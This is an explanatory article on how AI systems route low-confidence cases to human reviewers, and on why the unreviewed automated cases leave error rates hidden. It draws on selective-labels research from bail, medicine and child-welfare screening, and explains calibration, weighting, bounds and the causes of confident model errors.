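# Feedback from human review when an AI system chooses which cases people see

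## How systems decide which cases people see

Organisations that use AI for large numbers of decisions often let the system handle the cases it is confident about and have people check the rest. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates content along these lines. Software acts on posts that clearly break the rules, people judge the doubtful ones, and the company trains the software on every decision those people make. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), language models now also remove posts from the review queue when they are "highly confident" that the posts break no rule. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models have replaced roughly half of all human review requests.

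Routing is the step that decides whether a case goes to a person. An automated case is one the system handles without human review, and a reviewed case is one that a person checks because routing sent it to them.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the idea of letting a classifier decline some inputs to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of inputs it declines. Later research on "learning to defer" also considers the person who takes over. Mozannar and Sontag use two functions, a classifier that answers and a "rejector" that chooses between the classifier and the expert, and they count the losses from both the classifier and the expert.

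Routing also determines which cases get a label, the machine learning term for the recorded correct answer. A reviewer's decision usually becomes the label, but automated cases get none. If the system is confident and wrong about an automated case, the review process does not record the mistake.

### From arrival to log

A system that assigns business transactions to accounts, like the one in *Knowing What You Know* (2026), might use a confidence score to decide which transactions people see. For each transaction, the model proposes an account, and the model or the software around it attaches a score that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. If the score is at or above a threshold, say 0.90, the proposed account takes effect at once. Otherwise, the transaction joins a queue, where a person eventually confirms or corrects the account. The system then files a record.

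| Field in the record | Reviewed case | Automated case |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Travel | Office supplies |
| Confidence score | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Reviewer's decision | Corrected | (empty) |
| Label | Training | (empty) |

Cases the system handles automatically never get labels, and labels for reviewed cases can be slow to arrive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that passes some questions to experts with limited time. In this setting, an accepted answer never gets a label, and a deferred question gets one only once it reaches the front of the queue.

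Confidence scores can be produced in several ways. A model that picks from a fixed list of options can report the probability it gives to its choice. A language model can state a percentage in its answer, or it can answer the same question several times, with the number of matching answers used as the score. Saketos and colleagues use repeated answering as their standard example. In *Knowing What You Know*, a second model learns from the logs how likely a person is to confirm the first model's prediction. Its inputs include the first model's raw confidence, how often reviewers have confirmed predictions for the same vendor, and how unusual the amount is for that vendor.

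The threshold can be a fixed score or a fixed share of the work. *Knowing What You Know* uses a fixed share and sends the 20% of transactions with the lowest scores to people. A fixed share keeps the reviewers' workload steady, while a fixed score increases it whenever a batch of harder cases arrives.

### Coverage, error rate and calibration

Write $s$ for a case's confidence score, $\tau$ for the threshold, $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer and $y$ for the correct one. Coverage is the share of cases that the system automates:

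$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } s \ge \tau}{\text{number of cases}}$$

The error rate among automated cases, which the research literature calls selective risk, is

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } s \ge \tau \text{ and } \hat{y} \ne y}{\text{number of cases with } s \ge \tau}$$

Anyone with the log can compute coverage from the scores alone. Computing the error rate requires $y$ for the automated cases, which is the empty field in the table above.

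A confident error, counted in the numerator of the second formula, is a wrong answer with a score high enough for the system to automate it. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes one from a Dutch study of breast cancer screening. The researchers studied 41,469 past mammograms, using half of the patients to set thresholds and the other half to test them. Their AI model decided alone on the 38% of exams where it was certain, and two radiologists read each of the others. This approach detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam. But the model was certain that one 52-year-old woman's exam was normal when she had an early form of cancer. The first radiologist had also cleared her, but the second had not. The researchers could find this error only because radiologists had read all the exams years before.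 If the system had been in use then, no radiologist would have read hers.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and actual accuracy. If a system is calibrated, answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The usual way to measure it is to sort $N$ answers into bands by score and compare, band by band, the average score with the share of right answers:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

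where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$. This formula needs $y$ as well.

Where people know every answer, as on a test set, a good score sorts cases well. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses among listed options, with a calibration error of 2.0% on a public leaderboard's sample. The model is right on 81.5% of all answers. It is right on 97.4% of the 56% of answers with a score of 0.9 or more, so about 39% of the answers with lower scores are wrong. Even so, 0.72% of all its answers are wrong with a score of at least 0.95. The 2.0% is also an average over different kinds of question, and the calibration error is 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions.

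Other scores sort cases much less well. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents answer audit questions about patient records and state their own confidence. On the half of cases where each agent was most confident, accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 83.7% across agents. Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate cases that share a score. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only policy that met the study's reliability target with that agent sent every case to a person.

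These measurements come from evaluations in which the researchers knew the correct answers. Chatrath and colleagues note that once an agent is in use, whether it succeeded on a given case is "generally unknown".

### Two worlds with the same log

An invented example shows how much information can be missing when the field is empty. A system with a threshold of 0.90 receives 100,000 cases a month. It automates 80,000 and sends the other 20,000 to reviewers, who overturn the model's answer in 3,000 of them, or 15%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the reviewers are always right.

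In world A, 400 of the automated answers are wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. In world B, 2,400 are wrong, a rate of 3%, and 800 of those errors are in one group of 1,000 similar cases with scores of about 0.97. Both worlds have the same cases, answers and scores. They differ only in which automated answers are correct, and the system doesn't record that in either world.

| Quantity | World A | World B | In the log? |
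|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Cases reviewed | 20,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Errors caught by reviewers | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Overturn rate | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| Average score of automated cases | 0.97 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Confident errors | 400 | 2,400 | No |
| Error rate among automated cases | 0.5% | 3% | No |
| Share of all the model's errors that reviewers caught | 88% | 56% | No |

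The first four rows, which a manager's dashboard would probably show, are the same in both worlds. The overturn rate covers only the 20,000 cases that people saw, and review volume depends only on the scores and the threshold. The 3,000 errors caught are 88% of the model's errors in world A but little more than half in world B, so the count alone does not show how well the safeguard works. A year of such months would not help distinguish the two worlds, because it would produce the same log twelve times.

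What customers experience does differ. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the whole arrangement as

$$R = c \cdot a + (1 - c) \cdot a_h$$

where $c$ is coverage, $a$ is the accuracy of automated cases and $a_h$ is the accuracy of cases after review. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 1 = 99.6% for world A and 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 1 = 97.6% for world B. That is six times as many wrong outcomes, and the log contains no value for $a$.

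The scores alone cannot show whether we are in world A or world B. If the average automated case has a score of 0.97, then 3% of them should be wrong, which points to world B. But this assumes that the scores are calibrated above the threshold, where the system collects no labels. World A is also possible if the scores there are too low.

Suppose the assumption does hold. The automated cases in world B then split into two bands:

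| Score band | Cases | Average score | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 20,000 | 0.94 | 1,200 | 94% |
| Above 0.95 | 60,000 | 0.98 | 1,200 | 98% |

Accuracy equals the average score in each band, so the calibration error over the automated cases is zero. Yet the upper band contains the group of 1,000, which should have about 30 errors at a score of 0.97 but has 800. The other 59,000 cases in the band offset this, with 400 errors where their scores imply about 1,170. Because calibration error compares averages over a band, it can be zero even when the model gets most cases in a small group wrong.

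World A is worse calibrated by the same measure, even though the other world has six times as many confident errors. World A's automated answers are right 99.5% of the time but have an average score of 0.97, so its calibration error is at least 2.5 percentage points.

A system's blind spot is the set of automated cases for which it collects no labels. In the example, these cases make up 80% of the work.

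### Why uncertain cases go to people

It makes sense to send people the cases with low scores because review is expensive and uncertain cases contain more errors per hour of review. In the invented example, a reviewer who gets through 20 cases an hour would find 3 errors in an hour on the queue. An hour on automated cases drawn at random would turn up 0.6 errors in world B and 0.1 in world A.

Results from real models are similar. In Allahyar and colleagues' results, the 44% of answers with scores below 0.9 contain about 92% of the errors. If reviewers corrected every error in those answers, the share of wrong answers would fall from 18.5% to about 1.5%. Reviewing a random 44% just as thoroughly would leave it above 10%.

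People need to review fewer cases when a score better separates an AI system's correct answers from its wrong ones. Two of the agents tested by Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when working alone. Reaching 76% reliability with statistical confidence required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5, assuming reviewed cases end up right 90% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to Sonnet 5's confidence, which separated its successes from its failures more sharply.

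The same advice follows from comparing the costs of errors and reviews. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a review cost $c$. If the model is right with probability $p$, automating the case costs $1 - p$ on average, so the system should automate when $1 - p < c$, or equivalently when $p > 1 - c$. This is the rule in the literature on rejection. Under it, a threshold of 0.90 means that the operator treats one wrong answer as costing as much as ten reviews.

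Later versions model human review more realistically. Mozannar and Sontag allow for reviewers who make mistakes. If all errors are equally bad and review carries no penalty, the system should hand a case over when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Saketos and colleagues add a queue, so each review takes the expert's time and also delays later cases. The best threshold then depends on how many cases are already waiting, and the system can't defer any cases when the queue is full.

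Each of these rules uses the real probability that the answer is right, but a working system has only the score and uses that instead. Over most of world B this does no harm. Even in the lower of the two automated bands, only 6% of answers are wrong, and since an error costs as much as ten reviews, letting those answers through costs less than reviewing them. Raising the review threshold to 0.95 would not obviously be worth the money. It would double the reviewers' work and catch 1,200 more errors, but it would still leave out the group of 1,000, whose scores are about 0.97.

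The substitution fails badly in that group. Based on the score, the group should contain 30 errors, equivalent to 300 reviews, so the system automates the cases and avoids 1,000 reviews. The group actually contains 800 errors, equivalent to 8,000 reviews. A reviewer would find 16 errors an hour there, more than five times the rate in the queue, but the system sends none of those cases to a person.

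## What reviewed cases can and cannot show about the rest

Court records have a gap much like the empty label field. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court learns whether the defendant would come back for their hearing only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example of selective labels, meaning data in which a decision about a case determines whether anyone observes its correct answer. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for the people in jail.

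Medical researchers knew of a closely related problem decades earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias". If doctors establish who has a disease only among the patients they choose for a definitive test, results from those patients can give a misleading estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy.

An AI system with a confidence threshold also produces selective labels, but its decisions are simpler than a judge's. A judge may act on facts missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Two defendants with identical records can therefore get different decisions, and the one who is released may be the safer one. Statisticians use the term "unobserved confounder" for a hidden factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. Adjusting for the recorded facts does not remove its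 influence.

A threshold leaves no room for this. Routing compares a recorded score with a fixed number, so two cases with the same score get the same treatment, whether or not the model's answers are right. Write $R = 1$ if a person reviews the case and $e = 1$ if the model's answer is wrong. Then

$$P(R = 1 \mid s, e) = P(R = 1 \mid s)$$

Statisticians say that labels are "missing at random" when the choice of which cases get labeled depends only on observed facts, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) applies the term to selective labels of this kind. The name is confusing here because selection by a threshold isn't random.

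The problem is a different condition, overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that overlap, which they call positivity, often fails even when judges make the decisions. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. When a system uses a threshold to choose which cases people review, overlap fails for every case it handles automatically.

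| Condition | Bail judge | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The decision depends only on recorded facts | Often false | True |
| Every kind of case has some chance of getting a label | True for most defendants | False for every score at or above the threshold |

A single figure for a model's performance requires both conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single figure under versions of both, but only a range of possible values when a judge may know more than the data contain.

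### Why weighting breaks down

The standard correction for uneven review is inverse-probability weighting. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that a person reviews case $i$. The estimated error rate over all $N$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose reviewers see a random quarter of 400 similar cases and find 10 wrong answers among those 100. Each reviewed case has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 because it represents itself and three unreviewed cases, so the estimate is 40 errors among the 400. The estimate is right on average because $R_i/\pi_i$ has an average of 1 whenever $\pi_i$ is above zero, where $\pi_i$ is the chance that case $i$ is reviewed and $R_i$ is 1 if it is reviewed and 0 if not. Small chances of review make the estimate noisy, since one error found in a case with a 1 in 1,000 chance of review counts as 1,000 errors.

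For an automated case, $\pi_i$ and $R_i$ are both zero, so its term in the sum is zero divided by zero. Giving reviewed cases larger weights would not help, because none of them has a similar score.

Software may still report an error rate. In the invented example, each of the 20,000 reviewed cases was certain to be reviewed, so each has a weight of 1. If the program skips the automated cases, it divides the 3,000 errors by $N$, which is 100,000, and reports 3%. That is correct only if every automated answer is right. A common variant divides by the total of the weights instead, which gives 3,000 out of 20,000, or 15%. This assumes that the model is wrong as often when it is confident as when it is not. The true rate is 3.4% in world A and 5.4% in world B.

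Leaving out the score and describing each case by something coarser, such as the type of transaction, restores overlap but makes the score a confounder. Every type has some chance of review, but within a type the score determines which cases people review, and it also predicts which answers are wrong. If 20% of every type goes to reviewers, each reviewed case gets a weight of 5, and the estimate is 15% again.

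### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the automated cases, the log still limits the error rate. Let $q$ be the unknown error rate among automated cases. Over all cases, the model's error rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times q = 0.03 + 0.8q$$

Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, the total lies between 3% and 83%. Both worlds fall near the bottom of this range. At the top, every automated answer is wrong, which is extremely implausible for a deployed system, but we can't rule it out from the log.

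The width of the range equals the coverage, 80 percentage points here, and collecting more months of data doesn't change it. Only labels for more kinds of case can narrow it. If the operator of world B raised the threshold to 0.95, reviewers would find 1,200 more errors and the range would become 4.2% to 64.2%.

With bounds this wide, it can be impossible to tell even which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which a quarter of the population has labels, half of them zeros and half ones. One model always predicts zero and the other always predicts one, so each is wrong on half the labelled cases. If every hidden label is zero, the first model is wrong on 12.5% of the population and the second on 87.5%. If every hidden label is one, the error rates are reversed, but the available records are the same.

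Anyone who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the automated cases.

### Extending the calibration curve

The most natural assumption is that the pattern below the threshold continues above it. Suppose the reviewed cases in the example divide like this:

| Score band | Cases | Average score | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 4,000 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 75% |
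| 0.80 to 0.90 | 16,000 | 0.875 | 2,000 | 87.5% |

Accuracy equals the average score in both bands, so a straight line through the two points predicts 97% accuracy at a score of 0.97. But other curves fit the same two points. The error rate halves between the bands, from 25% to 12.5%, as the average score rises by 0.125. If it keeps halving at that pace, errors will fall more slowly than on the straight line. Accuracy could also stop improving at the threshold.

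| Assumption about cases above the threshold | Error rate among automated cases | Error rate over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy follows the straight line | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Error rate halves with each rise of 0.125 | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy stays at 87.5% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| *Actual figures in world A* | *0.5%* | *3.4%* |

More reviewed cases and finer bands would help an analyst choose among curves below 0.90, but the curves could still differ above it. The straight line happens to be accurate for world B, but it overstates the errors in world A's automated cases by a factor of six.

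A weaker assumption gives a range that is easier to defend. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, the model's error rate on automated cases is no higher than in the best reviewed band, and its total error rate is between 3% and 13%. Even if the model gets most of a small group of high-scoring cases wrong, which would break the assumption, the range may still be about right, because 1,000 cases can move the total error rate by at most one percentage point.

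The reviewed cases are most informative about cases that score just above the threshold. Unless accuracy changes sharply at the threshold, cases at 0.89 are a fair guide to cases at 0.91, and an operator can use them to decide whether to lower the threshold a little. The reviewed cases are a much worse guide to the 60,000 cases above 0.95.

Some confidence scores show no trend to fit a curve to, such as the 100% that Gemini models often reported in Chatrath and colleagues' tests. A straight line through calibrated points would predict no errors at 100% confidence, but even the best agent in the study was wrong on about a sixth of the cases in its more confident half.

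### Trusting the scores themselves

A team can also skip the curve and read the scores as probabilities. In the example this gives the same 3% error rate as the straight line, but the justification is different. It usually rests on a test set with known answers for every case, including those with high scores, which is evidence the team can't get from the log.

How much the scores can show about unreviewed cases depends on how the calibration error compares with the error rate the team wants to estimate. If the scores above the threshold were off by 2 points, the average in Allahyar and colleagues' results, an estimate of 3% would mean the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. If they were off by 7.5 points, as on that study's knowledge questions, it could be anywhere from 0% to 10.5%. A calibration error of 2 points is good by most standards, but it is too large to tell a system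 with 1% errors from one with 5%. The test set must also resemble the cases that arrive in use.

Good results on labelled cases also do not show which model's scores to trust on unlabelled ones. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could learn whether the patient would have recovered with continued care, because doctors limited treatment or another fatal condition intervened. Several models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave the others substantially different probabilities of recovery. Comparing the models only on known outcomes would have given little reason to prefer one, although the choice mattered most for patients whose outcomes were missing.

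### Differences in leniency

Courts have many judges, and some release more defendants than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method called contraction on this difference. It compares a model with human judges without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done, and it works even if judges act on facts missing from the data. The judges must hear similar mixes of cases, and the steps are:

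1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants, and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Keep the defendants whom the judge released, since the data record their outcomes.
3. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until the share still released matches that of a stricter judge.
5. Count the failures among those who remain, divide by all of the lenient judge's cases, and compare the result with the stricter judge's failure rate.

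Suppose the lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people. To imitate a judge who releases 80%, the analyst treats as detained the 100 released defendants whom the model ranks as riskiest. If 50 of the other 800 fail to appear, the model's failure rate is 5% of all 1,000 cases. A real judge who releases 80% and has a failure rate of 7% does worse than the model. The analyst knows every outcome used here because the lenient judge released those people.

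The method can only make a release policy stricter. It cannot evaluate a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and it assumes the model would also have jailed the 100 people whom that judge jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on real data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the same idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge hears a case there depends largely on who is working when it comes up, so assignment is close to random. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and cut crime, defined as failure to appear in court, by 18.7%. If they had jailed defendants in order of the model's predicted risk, they could have achieved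 the same cut by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% cut by jailing the full 13.0 points more.

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model made every release decision, which would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed. Because those people's outcomes were unknown, the researchers used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the model could reduce crime by about 25% at the same release rate. This estimate assumes that information the judges had and the model lacked matters little. The researchers tested the assumption in several ways and found similar results, but the comparison of strict and lenient judges does not depend on it.

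Using a fixed threshold to choose cases for review is like having one judge decide which defendants to release. Review corresponds to release because it produces the label, and every case at or above the threshold gets the same decision. Differences among reviewers don't help show what the unreviewed cases are like, because although one reviewer may overturn more answers than another, both see only the cases routed to them.

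Some systems vary their cut-off, though, because they review a fixed share of cases, as in *Knowing What You Know*, or adjust to the length of the queue, as in Saketos and colleagues' model. If the cut-off in the invented example rose to 0.95 on some days, reviewers would label cases between 0.90 and 0.95 on those days, and the operator could use those labels to estimate the error rate for the same band on other days. This requires the cases to be similar across days, which is doubtful with a fixed share because the cut-off rises when a batch contains more high-scoring cases.

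Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, also use the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes. The idea is that a judge who released nearly everyone would reveal nearly everyone's outcomes, and the trend from strict judges to lenient ones helps estimate what that judge would see. For a threshold, the equivalent is a day on which people review every case. If the threshold never goes above 0.95, the trend has to be extrapolated to the remaining 60% of cases, which is the same problem as with the calibration curve.

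### Agreement among experts

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a way to fill in missing labels where overlap fails because people always make the same decision. They assume that experts are probably right when they consistently treat a kind of case the same way. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of getting the decision that would reveal its outcome, they add the case to the training data with the experts' implied answer as its label. They then apply inverse-probability weighting to the expanded data, in which every kind of case has some labels.

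They tested this on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The label is whether a child went to live outside the home within two years, and it is available only for investigated reports. The added cases made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because there were few reports that the workers would almost certainly dismiss.

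In a second version of the data, the researchers replaced some decisions and outcomes with artificial ones so that the workers were always right when they dismissed a report. A model trained only on investigated cases then performed very badly on part of its range, which was visible only when the test data included the dismissed reports. The experiment shows how much a model can get wrong outside its labelled cases. It isn't evidence that consistent experts are right, because the researchers built that into the artificial data. They leave the question of shared misconceptions and biases among experts to later work.

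The assumption helps little when a system sends people only the cases below a confidence threshold. Call workers had at least looked at the reports they dismissed, but no person has seen the automated cases. Above the threshold, the model is the only consistent decision-maker. Using its confident answers as labels assumes that it makes no confident errors, which puts the example's error rate at 3%, the bottom of the worst-case range.

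Experts can instead give opinions on the cases without labels. In Shen and colleagues' study, three to five clinicians judged each of the 1,429 patients and estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued. The researchers treat these estimates as imperfect evidence of what experts believe, since the true outcomes can never be known. When they trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts on these patients, it generally became less accurate on patients with known outcomes. With most automated cases, by contrast, a person can still review the case and record a real label.

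### Domain constraints

Outside knowledge can also narrow down what the hidden cases could look like. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studies medical testing, where doctors learn whether a patient has a disease only if someone orders a test. It adds two constraints to a statistical model of who gets tested and who is ill. The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the population that has the disease, which public health statistics often supply. The expertise constraint is the assumption that doctors and patients allocate tests mostly by risk, so that some features, such as height, affect testing only through their effect on risk.

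Their main case is breast cancer among 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a British health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those received a cancer diagnosis. The researchers set the rate for all the women at 2%. Tested women with a diagnosis make up 0.51 × 3%, or about 1.5%, of the whole group, which leaves about 0.5% for cancers among the untested 49%. The rate among untested women is therefore about 1%, a third of the rate among tested women.

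Without the prevalence constraint, the model learned that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts earlier medical evidence. The tested women, who make up the labelled data, show the same pattern. Mammograms are unusual before 50 in Britain, and the younger women who have one are at much higher risk than those who don't. The model reached the wrong conclusion by extending the pattern to everyone. With the constraint, it learned a more accurate trend.

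Checking the untested women was harder. Among those who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth the model rated most at risk had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% of the fifth it rated least at risk. Among tested women, the figures were 6.0% and 1.8%. This is good evidence that the model ranks untested women sensibly, though it covers only those who returned.

For the invented system, the equivalent of prevalence is the model's total error rate. If an operator somehow knew that it was 5.4%, the rate among automated cases would follow at once:

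$$q = \frac{5.4\% - 3\%}{0.8} = 3\%$$

A one-point uncertainty in the total becomes a 1.25-point uncertainty in $q$. There are national statistics for cancer but not for a model's errors, and knowing the total would not be enough to locate the errors.

Operators are more likely to know something about the correct answers. Suppose a payments company learns from its banks that 1,600 of the 80,000 payments it automated were fraudulent, but its model flagged only 400 of the 80,000 as fraud. The model must have missed at least 1,200 frauds. If any of the 400 flagged payments were legitimate, it made more errors, because each of those means one more missed fraud.

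The expertise constraint has no useful counterpart here. A doctor's order for a test is evidence that the patient looked ill, and Balachandar and colleagues' model learns from it. A threshold selects cases using only the score, which removes hidden confounding but also means that automating a case gives no information about the answer beyond that score.

### When people choose what to escalate

Few working systems rely on a threshold alone to choose cases for review. Customers may be able to ask for a human decision, and staff may pull out an automated case that looks odd. This gives some automated cases labels, so overlap may hold for some kinds of case. But the choice to review them depends on facts that the log may lack, such as a phone call from an angry customer, so confounding is still a problem.

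Suppose staff escalate 1,000 of 10,000 similar high-scoring cases, and reviewers find that the model was wrong on 200 of the 1,000. Weighting each reviewed case by 10 gives an estimated error rate of 20% for all 10,000. This is probably too high, because staff tend to escalate answers that look wrong. With no assumption about the other 9,000 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

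Mansouri offers a way to choose something in between, by limiting how far hidden cases can differ from labelled ones of the same kind. The odds for the hidden cases must lie within a factor $\Gamma$ of the odds for the labelled ones, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the escalated cases, the odds of an error are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With $\Gamma = 4$, the odds among the other 9,000 lie between 0.0625 and 1, so their error rate is between 5.9% and 50%. The rate for the whole group is then between 7.3% and 47%. If the operator is also sure that staff escalate wrong answers more readily than right ones, the upper end falls to 20%.

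$\Gamma$ can't be estimated from the data, so it has to come from knowledge of the work or from additional labels. The method also requires overlap, meaning labelled cases of each kind for reference, so it can handle escalations but not selection by a threshold alone.

Mansouri also used the limit to decide which hidden labels to recover first, in an experiment on loans with known repayment outcomes. The goal was to reduce uncertainty about a model's largest losses. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels, chosen by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost, removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same share was chosen at random.

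The choice of which labels to recover depends on the assumed limit, $\Gamma$. If 3% of the labelled answers of some kind are wrong and $\Gamma$ is 2, the error rate among the hidden ones can only be between 1.5% and 5.8% under this limit. Because that range is small, cases of this kind rank low on the list of labels to recover, even if the model is actually wrong on 80% of the hidden ones.

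## Why models are wrong with high confidence

In world B, a single group of 1,000 similar cases contains 800 of the 2,400 confident errors, at scores of about 0.97. Real models' confident errors, which machine learning researchers often call "unknown unknowns", also cluster in areas where a model is consistently wrong (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024, *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*). The main causes are gaps in the training data, drift, facts the model has no access to, and errors in the training labels. Another cause, specific to language models, is that they sometimes give the same wrong answer on every attempt.

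### Cases missing from the training data

A model can give a high score to a kind of case that never appeared in its training data. Suppose a very simple fraud model scores payments by the age of the account:

$$P(\text{legitimate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the age in years. The developers fitted this formula to accounts up to three years old, and for those it is accurate. A three-year-old account gets a score of 0.95. A six-year-old account gets 0.998, although the training data contained none. If thieves prefer old accounts whose owners have stopped checking them, the model is most confident where it is most often wrong. Nothing in the formula lowers the score as cases get further from the training data.

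Lippmann and colleagues tested whether adding the missing kinds of case to the training data reduces confident errors. They used two small language models, BERT and Llama 2, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. To collect more errors, they also altered some texts slightly without changing the right answer. One review complained that a film used stock footage in a "haphazard" manner, and changing that word to "thoughtless" produced a confident error. People or a larger language model then guessed what the errors had in common and wrote new training examples with the same features.

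The new examples enlarged the training sets by about 2%. After retraining, the models made 19% fewer confident errors on average, with similar overall accuracy. So gaps in the training data probably caused some of the errors. The experiment can't show what caused the other four-fifths, since the guesses may have missed the relevant patterns. Both models are old and small by current standards, and Lippmann and colleagues consider small models especially prone to confident errors.

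### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in their correct answers. A vendor might switch from selling stationery to selling software. The accounting model has received hundreds of confirmed stationery purchases from that vendor, so it assigns the software purchases to office supplies with high confidence.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) measured this effect on a public set of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted how users would rate films, and the confidence score for each prediction was the number of past ratings it was based on. Doku dropped the predictions with the lowest scores and calculated the typical error (the root-mean-square error, in rating points) of the rest. One test used people who were new to the model, and another used ratings made later than those the model was trained on.

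| Share of predictions dropped | Error for new users | Error for later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

For new users, every cut to the set of predictions reduced the error. For later ratings, the error was lowest after dropping 10% of the predictions, and dropping 25% made it slightly higher than dropping none. The differences are small, but dropping more predictions should have lowered the error. A person with hundreds of old ratings gets a high confidence score even if their tastes have changed since.

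Doku calls the problem with new users structural uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, and the problem with later ratings contextual uncertainty, which comes from missing context such as the passage of time. A count of past ratings measures only structural uncertainty. On the later ratings, disagreement among five models trained from different random starting points worked better than that count. Dropping the 25% of predictions on which the models disagreed most cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point as more predictions were dropped.

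### Facts the model never sees

Suppose the 1,000 cases in world B are purchases by one branch of a company. The branch buys stationery mainly to resell, so most of its purchases belong in inventory. The model's only inputs are the vendor, the amount and the description, and it assigns all 1,000 purchases to office supplies. Those inputs can't distinguish them from 26,000 purchases by other branches, all of which do belong in office supplies. The model is therefore wrong on 800 of the 27,000 purchases, or about 3%. A score of 0.97 is right on average for these purchases, and no model with the same inputs could improve on it.

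Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match the accuracy on labelled data, would not help with the branch's purchases. It gives cases with the same score the same new score, so all 27,000 cases would still share one score.

A test set might not expose the problem either. A random sample of 2,000 automated cases from world B would contain about 60 errors, about 20 of them among some 25 purchases from the branch. The model would look well calibrated if an analyst grouped the sample by score. Grouping it by branch would show that the model is wrong on about four in five of the branch's purchases, but the analyst would have to think of doing that and have a record of which branch each purchase came from.

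*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in models that predict which students will fail a course. Its hypothetical example is a mathematics course where most past students already knew much of the material, spent little time on the videos and passed. The model has no record of what students knew beforehand, so it treats little viewing as a sign of success. It then confidently predicts that a struggling student who also watches little will pass, and the teachers don't step in.

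The researchers then counted such errors in six real courses at a European university, using two types of model. They treated a prediction as confident if the predicted chance of failing was at most 25% or at least 75%. In an online course of 15,394 students, about 2%, or roughly 300 people, got a confident wrong prediction. In another, with 2,423 students, about 4% did.

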